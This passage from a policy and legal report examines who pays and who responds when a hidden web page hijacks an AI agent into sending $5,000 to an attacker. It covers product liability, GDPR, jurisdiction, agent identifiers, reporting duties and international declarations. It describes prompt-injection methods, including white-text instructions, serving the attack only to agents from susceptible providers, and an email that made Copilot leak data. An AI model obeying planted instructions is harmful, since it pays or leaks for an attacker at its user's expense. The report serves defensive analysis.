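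The FTC's case against Guess supports the idea that a company must guard against well-known attacks even when a criminal carries them out, but it is a weak precedent for a user who wants $5,000 back. The FTC charged Guess with deceiving customers about its security. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that the FTC can also treat poor data security as an unfair practice, which doesn't require a broken promise. But the Guess settlement doesn't bind other companies, and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act.

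Prompt injection also lacks the kind of reliable fix that programmers had for SQL injection. A duty modelled on Guess would therefore have to require reasonable precautions, such as confirming payments, rather than complete immunity. An agent provider that advertised its product as immune to injection would be in much the same position as Guess.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. Cybersecurity is part of the test for a defect. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim, so a provider could not avoid liability by blaming the attacker. It also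 can't exclude this liability in its contract terms.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, however.

| What the hijacked agent did | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Sent $5,000 to the attacker | No, because this is a purely economic loss |
| Deleted a family's photos | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| Deleted a company's files | No, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
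| Revealed private messages | Not for the loss of privacy alone, but yes for medically recognised psychological harm |

For damage that qualifies, the victim would still have to show that the agent was defective. The directive makes this easier: courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in complex cases, can presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection because researchers have discussed it publicly for years.

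### Losses and leaks caused by an operator's agent

In the worked case, the user is also the operator. If a bookkeeping firm had used the agent on a client's account, the client could sue the firm instead. The German law firm Heuking writes in *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026) that companies that use agents without adequate safeguards risk civil liability for poor organisation or breach of contract. The bookkeeping firm might then try to recover the money from the agent provider, subject to the cap in their contract.

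If the page made the firm's agent send client files to the attacker, the firm would also have duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The firm must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. An agent provider that processes the files on the firm's behalf must inform the firm of the breach without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

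People whose data leaked can claim compensation from the firm, and they have an advantage over someone who lost money. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. A firm that gave its agent access to every client's file for a task involving one client would find this difficult to prove. The court also accepted that people can be compensated for the fear that their data will be misused.

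### Which court, and whose law?

If the attacker lives in an EU country, the user can sue there. Article 7(2) of the Brussels I Recast Regulation also allows a claim where "the harmful event occurred". The Court of Justice has interpreted this as either where the defendant acted or where the damage occurred. For stolen money, the location of the bank account matters, but the court has also looked for other connections, and the victim's home doesn't automatically count as the place of damage. A German user with a German account could probably sue in Germany, while one who paid from a PayPal account in Luxembourg might first have to argue that German courts have jurisdiction.

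Under Article 4 of the Rome II Regulation, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, wherever the attacker was. If both sides live in the same country, courts apply that country's law instead. They may also choose the law of another country if it has a manifestly closer connection to the case.

Claims against the agent provider usually follow the rules for contracts. If the provider aims its business at the EU country where a consumer lives, the consumer can sue there and keeps the mandatory protections of that country's law, even if the provider is American. A business user may have agreed to sue only in California.

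If A is outside the EU, national law decides whether a court in D can hear the claim against the attacker. Even a successful claim may recover nothing, because A has to recognise the judgment before anyone can seize the attacker's property there. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which binds the EU, Britain and a few other countries, would probably not help even if A had joined. For this kind of wrong, it covers only injury and damage to tangible property, and the defendant must have acted in the country where the court sits. Here, the attacker took money from a bank account and acted in A rather than D.

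The user also has to identify the attacker and pay lawyers and translators to pursue $5,000 that may already be gone. Even Facebook's $873 million judgment against the spammer Adam Guerbuez ended in his bankruptcy.

### Should the agent provider pay?

The best argument for placing the loss on agent providers is that they can do the most to reduce it. A provider can require confirmation for new recipients, block a hostile page for all its customers and test its agent against new attacks. An individual user can do little beyond limiting the agent's access. Having to refund thefts would also give the provider a financial reason to take these precautions.

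A provider can also spread the cost of refunds across its users. If it has 10 million users and one in 100,000 loses $5,000 each year, annual refunds would total $500,000, or five cents per user. In April 2026, American Express became the first card network to launch this kind of purchase protection for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

But losses from injection may be harder to insure than one would expect from the five-cent figure, because a single attack can work on thousands of agents running the same model. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Strict liability might also make a provider refuse to handle payments, or charge careful users for the losses of those who turn confirmations off. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no provider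 to claim from.

A weaker objection is that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Banks already refund some card fraud they could not have prevented and treat the refunds as a cost of the service. Calling a provider negligent for every successful attack would be unfair, but a duty to refund doesn't have to depend on fault. The provider could cover thefts up to a fixed sum, unless the user had switched off a clear payment confirmation, and share the cost with the payment company that held the thief's account. Britain's scheme for deceived payers already splits refunds equally between the sending and receiving payment companies.

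Refunds may also let attackers off more easily, since a victim who has the money back may not bother to call the police. On the other hand, refunds would bring scattered losses together. A provider that had refunded thirty victims in thirty countries would have lost $150,000 and would hold the logs that connect the cases. It would have more reason than any one victim to trace the attacker, unless passing the cost on to its subscribers was cheaper. A duty to report refunded attacks to the police would reduce the risk that nobody pursues the attacker.

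## What would the proposals for governing AI agents add?

Most proposals for governing AI agents would make an agent harder to hijack, and a few would spread warnings about attacks faster. None would take down the page in B or return the user's $5,000. In the worked case, identifiers for agents would identify the victim's agent, not the criminal who wrote the page.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

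The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that companies in many countries choose to follow. In February 2026 it started a programme on agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents can prove their identity. NIST continued the identity work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second in a series of blog posts.

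*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the American security agencies NSA and CISA, would give an operator more practical help. It lists ten voluntary practices and uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier NIST publications used "AI". Its advice includes limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. That would have been enough in the worked case, because an agent doesn't need a payment account to research suppliers, and no page can make it pay from an account it can't reach.

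Another practice is to restrict the agent, where possible, to a list of approved websites. This would keep it away from the page in B, but also from every supplier the user hasn't heard of, which defeats the purpose of the research. The practices also include collecting and keeping evidence, which would help police in D because some agent providers keep no record of what an agent read. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little supervision. They think the practices may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents, but a bookkeeper with a browser agent is unlikely to read them.

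On November 9, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The new edition focuses on agents, according to a NIST bulletin from that day (NIST, 2026), and is open for comment until December 18. The catalogue's common terms could help in a cross-border case, since an expert in E may have to explain the attack to a judge in A, but they don't oblige anyone to prevent it.

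Singapore's framework is closer to the worked case because it is for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched it in January 2026 and updated it on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and end-user responsibility.

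The framework recommends human approval before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible step, which would include paying a new recipient. Since a misled agent may describe the attacker as a genuine supplier, the approval request should also show the recipient's account details and the page they came from.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Voluntary guidance can also carry some weight in a lawsuit. A user who sues an agent provider for carelessness could cite the American advice on limiting access as evidence of what a careful company does. The provider would reply that the advice was meant for laboratories.

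### Cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duty probably doesn't cover the agent in the worked case. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Planted instructions are such an attempt. The Act also mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, though it doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

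High-risk systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The duty would therefore cover the recruiter's system in David C's example, which a candidate tried to manipulate with hidden text in a CV. An assistant that looks for suppliers isn't on the high-risk list, even if it has access to a bank account.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

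Since August 2025, Article 55 has imposed a separate cybersecurity duty on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. They must protect the model and the machines it runs on, mainly against theft and tampering. A model protected in this way can still follow instructions hidden in white text on a web page.

### How an agent identifier works

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user,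 developer and deployer.

An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. A method called Web Bot Auth, which the internet's main standards body is still developing, prevents this with cryptographic signatures. The agent provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. When the agent requests a page from a site, the provider's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including that site's name and the signature's expiry time.

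The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the provider's private key signed that request, for that site, within the stated period. A copied signature fails on any other site and soon expires. Mail servers sign email in a similar way. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has used this method to sign its requests since 2025.

Such a signature shows which provider sent the agent, but not which user or session was involved. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting them by matching the agent's local identifier, which distinguishes it within one organisation's systems, to a global identifier that anyone on the internet can use to refer to it. The organisation can then confirm to an outsider that the agent exists.

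*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically without a central issuer. It also describes attributes that identify only a group, such as a fingerprint of the model's weights, which agents from the same release share. Such a fingerprint could help after an injection, because an attack that works on one agent often works on others with the same model. A provider that knew which release had followed the injected instructions could warn everyone using it.

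### Why it names the victim's agent

In the worked case, the agent in E sends a signed request to the server in B. The server's log now holds good evidence that this provider's agent fetched the page and of when it did so. If the payment order also carries an identifier, the bank can connect the order to the user in D. But D's police already know the user, and the user can tell them who provides the agent.

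An agent identifier would have identified the victim's agent, not the attacker. The attacker rented a server, uploaded some text without signing anything and waited, and agents can read a page that has no identifier. Even if the attacker had used an agent to write and upload the reviews, they could have run an open-weight model without an identifier.

Identifiers would still help with some parts of an investigation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says they would provide useful information for responding to incidents. Suppose the attacker had posted a hostile review on an honest shopping site. The site could check its log to see which providers' agents had fetched the review and warn those providers, who could then look for other thefts. This might connect complaints from different countries. A prosecutor could also use the log to prove that the agent read the review before it paid.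 But if the review were on a server rented by the attacker, the attacker could delete the log.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. Sites can already guess from technical details that a visitor is an agent, and a signature confirms it. The attacker in A could show the payment instructions only to agents from a provider whose model had obeyed them in tests, and show harmless reviews to everyone else, including the police. The provider could check for this by fetching some pages again without a signature and comparing the two versions.

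### Privacy and competition

A permanent identifier for an AI agent could make its user easier to track. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a newspaper and a dating site could combine their records of its visits. People who want privacy would then have a reason to avoid agents.

Supporters can reply that most sites need to know only which provider is responsible. All of a provider's agents can sign with the same key, while the provider keeps a record of which user is behind each agent and discloses it only when the law requires. This works well for a company with millions of customers but badly for a person who runs an agent at home and signs with their own key, because that key identifies them on every site.

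Identifiers could also help large companies keep out competitors. In its lawsuit over the Comet browser, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to block rival agents once it can recognise them. Content delivery networks could do the same for many sites at once.

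Anyone can create and publish a key for Web Bot Auth without asking permission, so a small provider can identify itself, but a site may still admit only the five largest providers. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, sites that deal only with agents could require identifiers, but this would be harder for sites that also serve people and ordinary software.

The case for identifiers is stronger when the agent itself does harm, for example by deceiving customers or flooding a site with requests. In cases of planted instructions, identifiers offer some help with evidence but do real harm to privacy and competition, and that help alone would hardly justify making them compulsory.

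### Does a hijacked agent trigger a duty to report?

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

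The Act covers products, including software that people install. A browser with a built-in agent is a product, and the maker's servers count as part of it if the agent can't work without them. An agent that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act.

It is less clear whether the page in B reveals a "vulnerability", which the Act defines as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The agent's tendency to follow the page's instructions looks like a susceptibility, though the page isn't a weakness in the product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A transcript and the loss of $5,000 would be fairly strong evidence of that.

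Companies already treat specific injections as vulnerabilities. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the weakness and gave it an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. A provider could still object that every language model is susceptible to injection, that this has been known for years, and that a new hostile page is therefore no more a new vulnerability than a new phishing email is, but Microsoft's response weakens that objection.

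Reporting a technique that gets past a product's defences would be more sensible than reporting every page that uses it, because a provider might otherwise have to file the same report every day. Even if an injection doesn't count as a vulnerability, a hijacking could be a "severe incident". Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, which include those that impair a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Good-faith tests by researchers don't trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability.

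The final report on an exploited vulnerability must include any available information about the malicious actor. In the worked case, that might include the address of the page and the attacker's payment link. These are useful leads, but the security teams that receive them exist to protect computers, and the Act doesn't require them to open a criminal investigation. The 24 hours also begin only when the provider learns of the attack, which could be weeks after it happens if the user first notices the payment on a bank statement.

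American guidance has a gap at the same point. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. Under a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is reasonable for engineers, who need to know whether an agent misbehaved by itself or followed an attacker's instructions. But a reporting system limited to control incidents would miss the theft in the worked case, which would have to be reported through ordinary cybersecurity channels.

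The division of work between companies is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May with more than 400 participants that covered attacks on AI systems and failures of the systems themselves. It leaves the sharing of incident information and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to future work.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Others joined later. By November 23, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

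The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) say they are committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. In the details, however, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

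The declaration could still lead to something useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. If one of them found the page in B, it could send the address to the others the same day, and they could all block it without a treaty. But the companies and governments listed on November 10 did not include Google, Meta, the United States or China.

A single $5,000 theft may also be too small to count as a serious incident. A company would have to add up many small thefts to recognise a campaign before deciding whether to send an alert. Governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders, but even thirty thefts of $5,000 would probably fall well short of that scale.

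Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. That would give them a strong reason to sign, but they could still comply without sending many alerts, because the text doesn't say when companies must send one.

### The UN call for a global framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal on November 23 at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on countries to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wants countries to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

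That would be very fast. The UN adopted its Cybercrime Convention five years after Russia proposed a negotiating committee, and talks on a protocol to it haven't begun. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure.

The UN's advantage is its broad membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the countries that attended, according to allAfrica, and an attacker can rent a server in any of them. Common tests could also reveal weaknesses that companies overlook. A UN scientific panel reported in November that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. An agent might therefore resist hidden instructions in English but follow the same ones in another language.

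Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further than the proposed framework. She agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. Applying the first idea to a hijacked agent could give a user in D a claim against a provider in E. So far the idea is only an answer to an interviewer's question, and nobody has worked out how a court in D would enforce such a claim.

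### The proposals applied to the worked case

The table shows what each proposal would do for the user in D if the companies and governments concerned followed it.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Stop the agent | Remove the page | Find the attacker | Compensate the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Yes, by limiting its access | No | Better records only | No |
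| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, updated in May | Yes, if a person checks the payment | No | No | No new right |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Only if the system is high-risk | No | No | No |
| Agent identifiers and signed requests | Partly in use, standard unfinished | No | No | Links victims and visits, doesn't name the author | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act reports | In force since September | Later users only | No | May pass on leads | No |
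| Paris Call | Political declaration | Later users only, if companies share alerts | No | No | No |
| UN framework | Call for talks | Perhaps, through common tests | No | No | No |

None of the proposals would help remove the page. Two signatories of the Paris Call, Microsoft and Hugging Face, host other people's files, but the declaration doesn't ask them to look for or delete planted instructions. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the agent provider to report an exploited vulnerability to the authorities, but not to the hosting provider in B or the registrar in C, who could take the page offline within hours.

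None of the seven proposals would directly identify the attacker. The best lead is the account that received the $5,000, but the proposals give no role to the company that runs it. An agent provider could send that company the payment link as soon as it confirmed the attack, and might get the account frozen before the attacker emptied it.

Compensation gets the least attention. The user would have the same uncertain claims against the bank and the agent provider as before, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover stolen money. Better security might even weaken a claim for carelessness, since a provider that had followed all the guidance could argue that it had taken reasonable care.
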